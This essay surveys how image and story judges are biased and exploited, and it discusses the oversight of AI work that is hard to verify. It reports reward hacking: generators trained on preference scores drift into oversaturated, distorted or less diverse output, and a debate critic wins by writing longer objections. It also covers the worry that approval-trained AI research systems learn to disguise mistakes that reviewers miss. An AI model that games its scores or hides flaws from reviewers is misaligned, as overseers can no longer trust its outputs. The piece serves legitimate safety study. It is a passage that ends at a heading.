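When people request attractive pictures, a judge that has learned general appeal can seem to measure how well a picture matches the request. Guo and colleagues separated the two by rewriting captions to request something unattractive. They paired each rewritten caption with one picture that follows it and one made from the original caption. They based the rewrites on 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, for which an existing guide defined what raters should consider bad. For each caption,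 they picked two to four of these qualities at random, and a language model wrote the bad versions into the request.

One request was for poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality look. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that followed the request and 11.56 to the cleaner picture that ignored it. HPSv3 made this kind of mistake in most of the pairs, while the other scorers did better.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Higher score for the more suitable picture |
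|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |

BLIP-L, like CLIP-L, only matches pictures with texts, and developers built several of the other scorers from models of this kind. The requests were therefore not too hard to understand. Guo and colleagues accept that preference scorers find pictures that people generally like, as their developers claim. The mistake is using such a score to measure whether someone got what they asked for.

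A judge that favored ugly pictures would have done very well on this test, because the picture made from the rewritten caption was nearly always the right answer. A stricter test would have the judge score the same two pictures against both captions, and give credit only when its choice changes with the caption.

Guo and colleagues found the same leaning in narrower tests. They edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, fearful or sad, and gave the scorers captions describing those emotions. HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one in only 19 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for BLIP. They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or harsh exposure, and generated a clean picture of each subject. Even when the caption specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of about 0 to 15.

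Part of the explanation may be how HPSv3's training data was selected. The data came only from raters whose choices matched those of professional artists at least 80 percent of the time, and it included only pairs with more than 95 percent confidence in the raters' agreement. Suppose one rater in ten likes a murky picture when it suits the subject. Whenever those raters disagree with the rest, agreement is at most 90 percent, so the pair is dropped. The murky pictures that remain are the ones nobody liked, perhaps because the murkiness was an accident, and a model trained on them learns that murky pictures always lose.

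Developers use this kind of filter to remove careless ratings, but it also removes consistent ratings that reflect unusual taste. They could use repeat ratings, as in a panel of designers, to tell which disagreements to keep.

### Looking for a hidden attribute

A judge can also favour something that no caption mentions. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 people ranked sets of four faces. The researchers told them that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. Some ranked the pictures by technical quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, they all rated how attractive each face was.

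When the researchers compared only the real photographs, which should have been about equally realistic, people in both groups tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. The effect was weaker among those judging technical quality. People rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so some may have called a face attractive partly because they had already ranked it first.

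The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They matched the less attractive real faces (average rating 34 out of 100) with the more attractive AI faces (68). The AI faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, enough to win roughly 67 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the selection, the real faces led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller (64 against 54). A straight line through the two results would put the AI faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. By that rough estimate, attractiveness accounts for about 105 of the 124 points.

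To test whether reward models had learned the same tendency, the researchers edited 100 photographs of faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness. They then measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of the edit. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences.

| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness | Strongest correlation |
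|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

ImageReward's raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and match with the text, with less emphasis on personal preference. That may explain why ImageReward differs, although a single model is weak evidence. Two scorers not trained on human preferences didn't show the pattern. Editing software can introduce faults that affect a score, so the researchers also checked real photographs. HPSv3's scores for these correlated with attractiveness at 0.35.

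Once an evaluator knows about such a bias, it is fairly easy to reduce. The researchers adjusted each score S with

S′ = S + β₀A + β₁,

where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They chose β₀ and β₁ to make the adjusted score depend as little as possible on A while staying close to the original. After they had set these numbers on 1,000 pictures from one generator, the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness on 9,000 others fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The adjustment would be wrong for a request that asks for an attractive face, and it can only correct for attributes that somebody has thought to measure.

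The editing method works for other attributes too. An evaluator could take one bakery poster and change only the customer's face, the golden light or the steam rising from the loaf. If the owner doesn't care about steam, adding it shouldn't make the judge's score jump.

### Checking that the metric can tell systems apart

A measure may be free of obvious bias and still give every system about the same score. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to describe the purpose, audience and desired outcome of each of 989 design templates. It compared their answers with one-sentence descriptions written by people, using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning.

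The models scored 89.6, 89.0 and 88.5 out of 100. On a second measure of similarity, with the same scale, they scored 92.7, 91.4 and 92.3, which reverses the order of the last two. The researchers explain that both measures give high scores for getting the topic right. A model that recognises a food promotion will score well even if it says the aim is to build the brand when the design advertises a limited-time offer. With the same mistake, the bakery could get a poster that makes people think of bread but doesn't bring them in on opening day.

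High scores may also hide that one picture can fit several purposes. Deganutti and colleagues suggest using longer descriptions that cover the audience, the platform and the emotional response separately. They left a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, out of the comparison because its long answers had lowered its BERTScore by about 35 points, to 54.1. The other three models' scores differed by about one point.

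Comparing answers with the wrong designs would show how low the scale goes in practice. If descriptions matched at random with other templates still scored 87, a score of 89 would mean very little. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test to see whether BLIP could match captions to about 10,000 real paintings. Its average score was 0.996 with the right captions and 0.086 after they shuffled them.

TasteBench has a related problem, because its pairs are too easy. All five models chose the same design as the experts in every book, brand and technical pair, and the experts themselves were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs. Wu and colleagues say that such a result should count as unmeasured rather than solved. The models differed only on the 80 visual pairs, where the best got 73 right and the worst got 67, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The test needs harder pairs, but experts may disagree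 about those, which would make the answer key less certain.

### Scorers fitted to one person

A judge could pass all these checks and still fail to predict what the bakery owner would like, since much of taste is personal. In *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection*, Ni, Tran and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a picture suits a particular person. In one task, a generator receives someone's past Instagram posts and a topic, and must produce a picture on that topic that would fit among the posts. In the other, it receives someone's Amazon reviews and must show a product in a setting that suits that person. A flashlight might appear on a hiking trail for a camper, or under the bonnet of a car for someone who does their own repairs.

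For the Instagram task, the researchers trained a scorer on many people's past posts and the posts that came next. It is used to match a generated picture to the right person's history from a group. This can show how recognisably a picture was made for one person, which a general score misses. A system called PMG had the highest average for general visual appeal, 5.84 compared with 5.45 for the researchers' own system, PEARL. But when the histories all came from people who post about similar subjects, the scorer matched PMG's pictures to the right person 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for PEARL's.

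The rest of the evaluation is rather circular. PEARL's planning model began as a version of Qwen2.5-VL, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its first training examples. For the Amazon task, later training rewarded pictures that a Qwen2.5-VL model rated highly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a larger Qwen2.5-VL model were the final judges, scoring the pictures from 1 to 5. Models from the same two families therefore helped train PEARL and then judged it. For the Instagram task, training rewarded similarity to the person's real next post on CLIP and DINO, and the researchers report both measures among their results. The test users were new, so PEARL hadn't memorised their answers, but it had been trained to score well on the same or similar measures.

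Human ratings could break this circularity, but Ni and colleagues had only one annotator, who compared 50 pairs of pictures without knowing which system had made them. On the Amazon task, the annotator thought PEARL's picture fitted the person's history better in 19 of 25 cases and PMG's in 4. On the Instagram task, PEARL won 16 of 25 comparisons with another system, Pigeon. If the two systems were equally good, PEARL would still do at least this well about 11 percent of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that the annotator was guessing at strangers' taste.

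The bakery owner's later choices could provide a better test. As with her rubric, an evaluator could fit a scorer to some of her choices, then test whether it predicts her later ones better than a general scorer does. The evaluator could also compare it with a scorer fitted to another bakery owner's choices. Suppose her scorer correctly predicts 74 of 100 new choices, the general scorer 66, and the other owner's scorer 65. Fitting the scorer to her choices would then have added about eight correct predictions, and no other model would have had to judge the result.

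Even an accurate scorer of this kind is based only on what she has liked before. Her Instagram feed may be full of rustic loaves on wooden boards because those photographs are easy to take in a bakery. A scorer trained on the feed would give a plain blue poster a low score, even though she wants blue for the opening.

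## Training a system on taste scores

An automatic judge that only ranks finished posters does limited damage, because the bakery owner can look at the posters and ignore the ranking. But developers also use such judges to train generators, and then the judge's mistakes can affect every poster she sees.

In each round of training, the generator makes several outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and a training program adjusts the generator to make outputs like the highest-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, the generator mostly produces what the judge scores highly, whether or not the judge is right.

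A judge that ranks ordinary posters well can still be a poor guide for training. Suppose it overrates posters with golden light, which 1 in 100 of the generator's posters have. About 2 percent of random pairs include such a poster, so the mistake can lower the judge's test accuracy by at most about two points. During training, however, every golden poster gets a high score, which makes the generator more likely to produce another. Golden light can then become a common fault in the posters. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure, or even while harming it.

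### A score that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of the problem, in which a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources but the system's score covers only some of them. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being. Total value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of these the score covered.

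A simpler example in the same spirit has only two features. A generator divides its effort between fidelity to what the owner meant, f, and polish, p, so that f + p = 1. The poster's true value is

V = √f + √p.

Because of the square roots, the first bit of effort on either feature helps more than the last. An even split is best, with a value of √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. A score that measures only polish rises whenever effort moves from fidelity to polish. Training on that score therefore pushes p from 0.5 to 1, and the true value falls to 1.

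| Polish, which is also the score | True value |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the generator starts at 0.2, training on polish helps the owner until it reaches 0.5. Past that point the posters get worse, but the score keeps rising as before, so the owner cannot detect the decline from the score. The posters decline more in the last step, from 0.9 to 1.0, than in all the steps from 0.5 to 0.9 combined.

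Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, training on any fixed, incomplete score can eventually make things worse without limit. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this depends on how far the neglected features can fall, and that the conditions exclude cases where things can only get so bad. The poster example is one of these cases, because its value never drops below 1. Neth proposes a condition that covers them too. Training will eventually leave people worse off than they started if some neglected feature is now above its minimum and every outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The example meets this condition from any starting point in the first four rows of the table. But the argument doesn't show how soon the decline begins, so developers need experiments to find out.

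### What training does to pictures

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on different scores. One was HPS, a predecessor of HPSv3 that predicts which pictures people will like. Two others measured how well a picture matched its prompt. One of these detected the requested objects, and the other used a model trained to judge the match.

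Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Training on either consistency score produced simple, less visually appealing scenes built around the requested object. With every score, the generator also made structural mistakes such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

The scores did little to discourage these mistakes. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures where people had found such faults in only one picture. HPS gave the better score to the picture without the faults in 108 pairs, little more than half. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since it can still recognize a chair with a twisted leg as a chair.

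The researchers therefore built a fault detector by asking a vision model whether a picture contained unrealistic faults. Software repeatedly reworded the question until the answers fitted a small set of labelled pictures. One final version included an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. The detector picked the faultless picture in 161 of the 202 pairs.

The table shows how GPT-4o rated pictures from the larger version of Janus-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1.

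| Scores used in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, object detector and fault detector | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Combining it with the object detector improved all three ratings, but many pictures still had oversaturated colours and distorted objects. Adding the fault detector raised realism further but lowered aesthetic quality, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

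The smaller version of Janus-Pro started with much lower ratings, and training it on HPS alone improved all three. That fits the poster example, where a generator with little polish gains from a score that measures only polish. But models produced all these ratings, so the study doesn't show how much people would have liked the changes.

The effect of a score also depends on the generator's existing style. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied inpainting, or filling in a missing part of a picture. The researchers had two generators produce 16 versions of each missing part, then trained each generator to prefer the version a scorer ranked highest over the version ranked lowest. Training with HPSv2 led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while training with PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones.

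Training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures garish but improved FLUX.1 Fill's plainer ones. A developer who tested HPSv2 only on FLUX.1 Fill might have concluded that it was safe to train with. When the researchers used more HPSv2 training data, ratings from several other scorers kept rising, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. The other scorers probably shared some of HPSv2's bias toward bright, detailed pictures.

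### Changes to the people in the picture

Optimising a score can change who appears in a picture even when the prompt stays the same. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the generators unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the random noise each picture starts from, to raise the picture's score. This shows how optimising the score shifts the pictures, although it isn't training.

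For one test, they found starting noise that produced, for example, an image of an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then raised the score and used a classifier to label the person's apparent race and gender before and after. Of the people first labelled as not White, the classifier labelled 89 percent as White after optimisation with HPS, 76 percent with ImageReward and 36 percent with CLIP. People first labelled as White nearly always kept that label. With ImageReward, more than 39 percent of the people first labelled as women were later labelled as men.

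The classifier was built on CLIP and can make mistakes, particularly on pictures that optimisation has distorted. But when the researchers optimised for lower scores instead, people who weren't White mostly kept their apparent race, so general distortion is unlikely to explain the pattern. HPS and ImageReward also tended to score pictures of White people higher in fixed sets of similar images.

A second test used prompts that specified race and gender but nothing sexual, such as one for a woman holding a phone. Optimising PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The share rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In the examples, people lost their clothes as the score rose.

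If the bakery owner asks for a picture of a baker and likes the draft, she may want better lighting but the same person. An optimiser that replaces the baker with someone else has changed what she approved. A measure of prompt adherence wouldn't detect the change, because the picture still shows a baker.

### Stories that begin the same way

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied training on taste scores in fiction. They couldn't have people judge every version of every writing model, so they first trained a large model as a reference judge, using votes for Reddit stories. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of story pairs not used in its training. They then used its verdicts on other stories to train two kinds of smaller judges. Answer-only judges named the better story without explanation, while thinking judges wrote out their reasoning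 first.

The researchers then used the smaller judges to train the writing models. For each prompt, a writing model produced two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. Training then made the model more likely to produce the preferred story and less likely to produce the other. Every ten steps, the reference judge and the judge used in training both rated the model's latest stories.

On fixed pairs of human stories, thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the answer-only judge produced the better writing model, according to the reference judge. At their best points, the models trained with answer-only judges were ahead by an average of 126 Elo, equivalent to winning about 67 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, training with a thinking judge that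 had 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better writing model than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3 percent. A developer who chose judges only by accuracy on a fixed test would have made the wrong choice in most of these cases.

One run shows reward hacking clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the writing model's rating from the thinking judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two judges' ratings are on different scales, so only the directions of change can be compared. By the reference judge's ratings, the earlier writing model would beat the later one about 85 percent of the time.

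A model with a high rating could still be repetitive. In one setting with an answer-only judge, 94 percent of the stories from the writing model's best point in training had the same opening line. The judge receives only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way. A reader might enjoy the first story but tire of the line after a few more.

These results depend heavily on the reference judge. It was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the other judges and the writing models, so it may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from the model trained with answer-only judges 42 times, which is inconclusive. The study gives good evidence that a judge's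 accuracy can be misleading, but because no people rated the stories, it doesn't show which kind of judge leads to stories that people prefer.

### How well the remedies work

**Several scorers.** Averaging scorers can cancel out opposite biases, such as HPSv2's preference for bright pictures and PickScore's for dim ones. Shen and colleagues retrained two generators on pictures ranked by the average of nine scorers. In their main comparison, GPT-4 rated the result second best in three of four tests and never best. But the best single scorer differed between the two generators, so averaging is useful to a developer who doesn't know which scorer to choose. In a blind comparison, thirty volunteers preferred the retrained FLUX.1 Fill to the original 45 percent of the time and called it a tie 40 percent of the time. They didn't compare it with versions trained on a single scorer.

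Averaging scores can't correct a fault that all the scorers miss, such as an extra arm. It can also hide a drop in one score behind gains in others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed to improve several scores together. It sets a separate target for each prompt, based on what the generator could already achieve. Even with this method, only 17 percent of pictures improved on all four scores.

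**Early stopping.** In another experiment, Ba and colleagues trained a generator only on CLIP. After 200 steps, its CLIP score had risen by 3.4 percent, while two scores that predict human preference had hardly changed. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3 percent, but the other two had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 percent. Stopping at 200 steps would have kept almost half the CLIP gain with very little loss on the other two scores.

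It is hard to know when to stop training. In runs by Raychev and colleagues that used thinking judges of the same size, one writing model peaked around step 320 and another, twice as large, peaked around step 130. A step limit that worked for the first would have stopped the second far too late. Neth points out that a developer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much, but even that requires a measure other than the training score.

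Developers can also penalise a generator for moving too far from its original behaviour, but this has a drawback too. Among the settings Raychev and colleagues tested, the weakest penalty gave the highest reference rating, 1,122, compared with about 378 for the strongest.

**Fresh human comparisons** of the generator's new outputs let developers update the judge during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in theory why this could work. In the poster example, once polish has reached 0.8, a little more effort on fidelity is worth twice as much as the same effort on polish. If people notice this and the new score rewards fidelity, training moves back towards the best balance. The updates must come before the generator has changed too much.

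Neth objects that people may not be able to measure what the score left out. Raters who see only the posters can't tell that the owner wanted rye bread instead of pastries, so their new choices would also miss what the owner wanted. For intent fulfilment, at least some comparisons should come from requesters with their own goals.

**Diversity targets.** A developer can reward a generator for making outputs that differ from one another. In the essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern argues that scoring works one at a time pushes models towards mass popularity, and proposes tests that compare many outputs. In one test, a model has to write a story unlike any it has already written. Such tests would catch a repeated opening line, but a generator could pass them by varying details that don't matter, such as the border colour on twenty otherwise identical bakery posters.

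The target must also cover the right set of outputs. Four varied drafts help the bakery owner choose, but the system might give the same four to every other bakery in town. She wouldn't notice because she sees only her own drafts, but customers who visit several bakeries might.

**Training only on what people agree about.** Suppose 55 of 100 bakery owners prefer painted posters and 45 prefer photographs. A generator trained on majority votes will end up making only paintings, which suits 55 owners. One that learns to make both well and lets each owner choose can suit all 100. Training could then concentrate on what almost everyone wants, such as correct dates, readable lettering and the right number of fingers, and leave colour, mood and style to the requester.

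The fault detector built by Hong and colleagues offers partial support. Adding it improved realism with every combination of scores they tried, but they didn't test it alone. Agreed criteria can also have side effects, such as the plain scenes that the object detector produced. And someone has to decide which features are faults, since a children's author may want a person with a bear's head.

Leaving style to the user also requires controls that work. The image generator Midjourney has a recognisable default style. Gwern reports getting better results after Midjourney let users reduce that style and personalise their pictures, but found the personalisation weak. This is one user's opinion, but it illustrates how a developer can keep a popular default without imposing it on everyone.

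### Signs of trouble

Developers can watch for several warning signs during training. Each sign could have another explanation, so seeing one is a reason to inspect the outputs before continuing.

| Warning sign | How to check | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises, but people don't prefer the new outputs | Blind comparisons with the original generator on the same prompts | Too few comparisons, or groups with opposite tastes |
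| Other judges' scores fall | Keep some judges out of training | Those judges have biases of their own |
| More outputs get worse on every score | Compare each output with the original generator's, instead of comparing averages | Chance differences between outputs |
| Openings, layouts or colours repeat | Look at outputs for many prompts together | The prompts are too similar |
| The people depicted change | Compare pictures before and after optimisation | The classifier makes mistakes |

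The first of these is the most direct, but it takes a fair number of comparisons. If people have no overall preference, the new generator will usually win between 40 and 60 percent of 100 comparisons, or between 45 and 55 percent of 400. A developer who collects only 100 could therefore miss a real improvement or decline of several percentage points. Raters should also say what they dislike, because complaints about golden light, for example, can show which of the judge's biases the generator has picked up.

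## Supervising work whose quality cannot be verified

Every remedy for reward hacking depends on someone noticing when the outputs get worse. The bakery owner can do this for posters by looking at each one and deciding whether it suits her. Noticing a decline is much harder when an AI system writes a long argument that its successor will be safe. Some researchers hope to have AI do much of that work, and they have proposed several ways to supervise it. Trying these methods on creative work would take few resources, but what we can learn from a trial depends on why the work is hard to check.

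### Why work resists checking

An argument that a new AI model is safe to release is either right or wrong, whatever its reviewers think of it, but experts could need months to find out which. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that the obvious check, releasing the model to see whether it causes harm, may also be dangerous.

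Whether the poster is what the owner meant depends on her. She can easily check by looking at it, although she can be wrong about her own choices. Designers may not learn from studying the poster, even at length, what she could quickly tell them.

Jurors for a literary prize, like the designers on a panel, can judge carefully and still prefer different works. There is no correct answer for them to find, and no one person's wishes determine which work should win. A vote picks a winner, but it doesn't show that the outvoted jurors made a mistake.

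Real tasks often mix these difficulties. The poster's date is either correct or incorrect, the right shade of blue depends on the owner, and good designers may disagree about the layout.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to separate some of these problems. In simplified notation, the value of a piece of work to an evaluator is

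G = Σ λₖrₖ,

where λₖ is how strongly the work has feature k, and rₖ is how much the evaluator cares about that feature. An evaluator who misperceives the work replaces λₖ with a belief, εₖ, so the rating is wrong by

Σ (εₖ − λₖ)rₖ.

Suppose the owner values readable lettering at 5 points and friendliness at 4. A friendly poster that nobody can read from across the street is worth 4 points to her. On her laptop the lettering looks fine, so she gives the poster 9. Showing her the poster from a distance would correct the mistake.

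A designer who stands in for the owner may instead perceive every feature correctly but give the shade of blue 1 point when the owner would give it 6. Looking harder at the poster won't help, because the error is in r. Most oversight proposals help people perceive the work more accurately, so they help much more with the mistake about the lettering than with the one about the blue.

### What the main oversight methods need

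Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise AI work they can't reliably judge unaided. Jan Leike, who has worked on the problem at OpenAI and Anthropic, described the idea these methods share in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024): judging work should be easier than producing it, and AI help should make judging easier still.

One method is to split a task into parts, have people judge the parts, and combine their verdicts. The parts must be easier to judge than the whole, and the verdicts need a sound rule for combining them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that hard research tasks always meet these conditions, because some parts are still hard to judge and mistakes in different parts may be related. A poster meets the conditions only partly. An overseer can check the date, the address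 and the size of the lettering separately, but a good photograph and a good typeface can look wrong together, and only the owner knows how much she would give up in one to improve the other.

AI-written critiques are useful only if people can confirm the flaws once they are pointed out. In experiments at OpenAI that Leike described, people inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions, and the researchers trained a model to find them. The trained critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but it was tested on the same kind of bug it had been trained on. With the critic, people were more accurate on average at telling working code from faulty code, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

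An overseer can confirm some flaws in creative work once a critic points them out, such as illegible text or a cropped date. But a critic cannot settle which of two competent designs the requester meant. If the critique is that a painted poster looks too nostalgic for the bakery, an overseer who has never met the owner cannot check whether that is right. A confident critique might even lead the overseer to reject the poster the owner wanted.

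In debate, AI systems argue for opposing verdicts in front of a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval rose as training continued but the accuracy of the solutions eventually fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate recovered

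(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 percent

of what the weak judge had cost.

But debate has its own form of reward hacking. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also removed some useful detail. The researchers could check the judge against correct answers. Without such answers for posters, a critic that won by writing more could be mistaken for a very perceptive one until someone asked the owner.

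*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate works without further training, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique.

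Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues didn't test creative work, but their conditions are a useful guide. A critic may well be better than a tired overseer at noticing a missing date, and the overseer can check for it. If neither has seen the owner's brief, the critic knows no more than the overseer about which blue she meant, and two rounds of argument won't change that.

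Studies of debate on contested questions don't fill the gap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) covers subjective questions, but its judges were language models and its design couldn't measure whether they judged correctly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used human judges, but the claims were factual and the debaters could cite sources for them. Model judges may also be poor substitutes for people here, given the difference reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

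Developers could also train a system on tasks that people can judge and rely on it to generalise to harder ones. This requires the easy and hard tasks to be alike in the ways that matter. Leike described a test in which a small model learned from correct labels, then labelled new examples to train a larger model. The larger model did noticeably better than the small one on a range of language tasks, but improved very little on it at predicting which answers people prefer, which is closer to taste. The test used GPT-4-class models, so newer ones may do better.

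A system trained on requesters who know exactly what they want might learn to read prompts carefully and to keep details correct, such as the colour of a shopfront. This could also help requesters who are less certain. But the system would still have to ask an unsure shop owner about preferences that her request doesn't reveal.

### Leike's account of hard, fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's spectrum from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

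In the 2024 talk, Leike reduced the supervision problem to a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is unknown, such as whether one response is better than another or whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. For now, developers can often pay people to answer, but that stops working when the tasks become too hard for them.

Leike suggested several partial ways to measure progress without the correct answers. Researchers can run a piece of code and see what happens. They can also use sandwiching, in which they compare supervisors' answers with better ones from experts to see how close an oversight method brings the supervisors to the experts. Eventually, no expert may be good enough. Researchers can then damage a piece of work on purpose and see whether the overseer notices, or train a model to hide flaws as well as it can.

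Some parts of a poster are easy to damage on purpose. Removing the opening date makes it worse for any bakery, but changing the background from blue to cream makes it worse only if the owner wanted blue. The researchers would have to ask her before they could mark the overseer's answer. Leike also warned that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that a good part of a year's research at Anthropic had made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks. The best guess was that reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks with known answers, so methods that help a judge reason can't improve its results there. This guess fits the story judges trained by Fein and colleagues, which were less accurate when they gave reasons before choosing. If that result is typical, votes on fiction may be poor data for developing methods to check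 research, where following an argument step by step should matter a great deal.

Leike cares about these hard, fuzzy tasks because he considers alignment research one of them, and his larger plan works only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. Alignment is the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. An earlier post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, set the goal of building a system that can make more progress on this problem than people can. That system would then help align its more capable successors.

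### Why errors gather where reviewers miss them

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. The research would end in an overall assessment of how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. That assessment depends on judgements people tend to get wrong, such as how well the results of an honesty test on a small model apply to a large one. Training on human approval would teach the AI systems doing the research to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes would mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

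As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 reports each contain one mistake, and that 80 of the mistakes are obvious and 20 are subtle. Reviewers catch nine in ten obvious mistakes and one in ten subtle ones, so they catch 74 and miss 26. If training removes exactly the mistakes they caught, 26 faulty reports remain, and a second review catches only about 9 of them. The research has improved because reviewers now miss about 17 mistakes instead of 26, even though they have become less useful, catching about 35 percent of mistakes instead of 74 percent.

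Training does damage if it disguises mistakes instead of removing them. If half of the 72 obvious mistakes that reviewers caught turned into subtle ones, reviewers would miss about 49. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often training removes mistakes rather than disguising them.

Another experiment that Leike described gives some support to the worry of Bowkis and colleagues about disguise. People had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. As a model was trained to get more answers right, people became worse at judging its solutions. When the researchers instead trained it to convince a small checking model, alongside a second model that tried to pass off wrong solutions, people became faster and more accurate. This suggests that training can also make work easier to check.

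Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why AI mistakes could be hard to catch. Some may be mistakes a person wouldn't make, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI can also produce more research than people have time to read, and could eventually produce arguments they can't follow.

Even sound studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Three studies that each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong will all be wrong 1 time in 1,000, but if all three rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, they will all be wrong 1 time in 10. Copies of one model may share many such assumptions, so an evaluator who replaces a panel of designers with five judges from the same model family runs the same risk.

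Bowkis and colleagues count writing as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, because people can give reliable feedback on it. They therefore argue that AI's success at writing doesn't show that skill spreads from mathematics and code to fuzzy tasks, since developers could train AI on writing directly. This argument seems right for competent prose but is less convincing for work that has to suit one requester, because other readers' feedback doesn't reveal what that person wants.

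### The case for optimism

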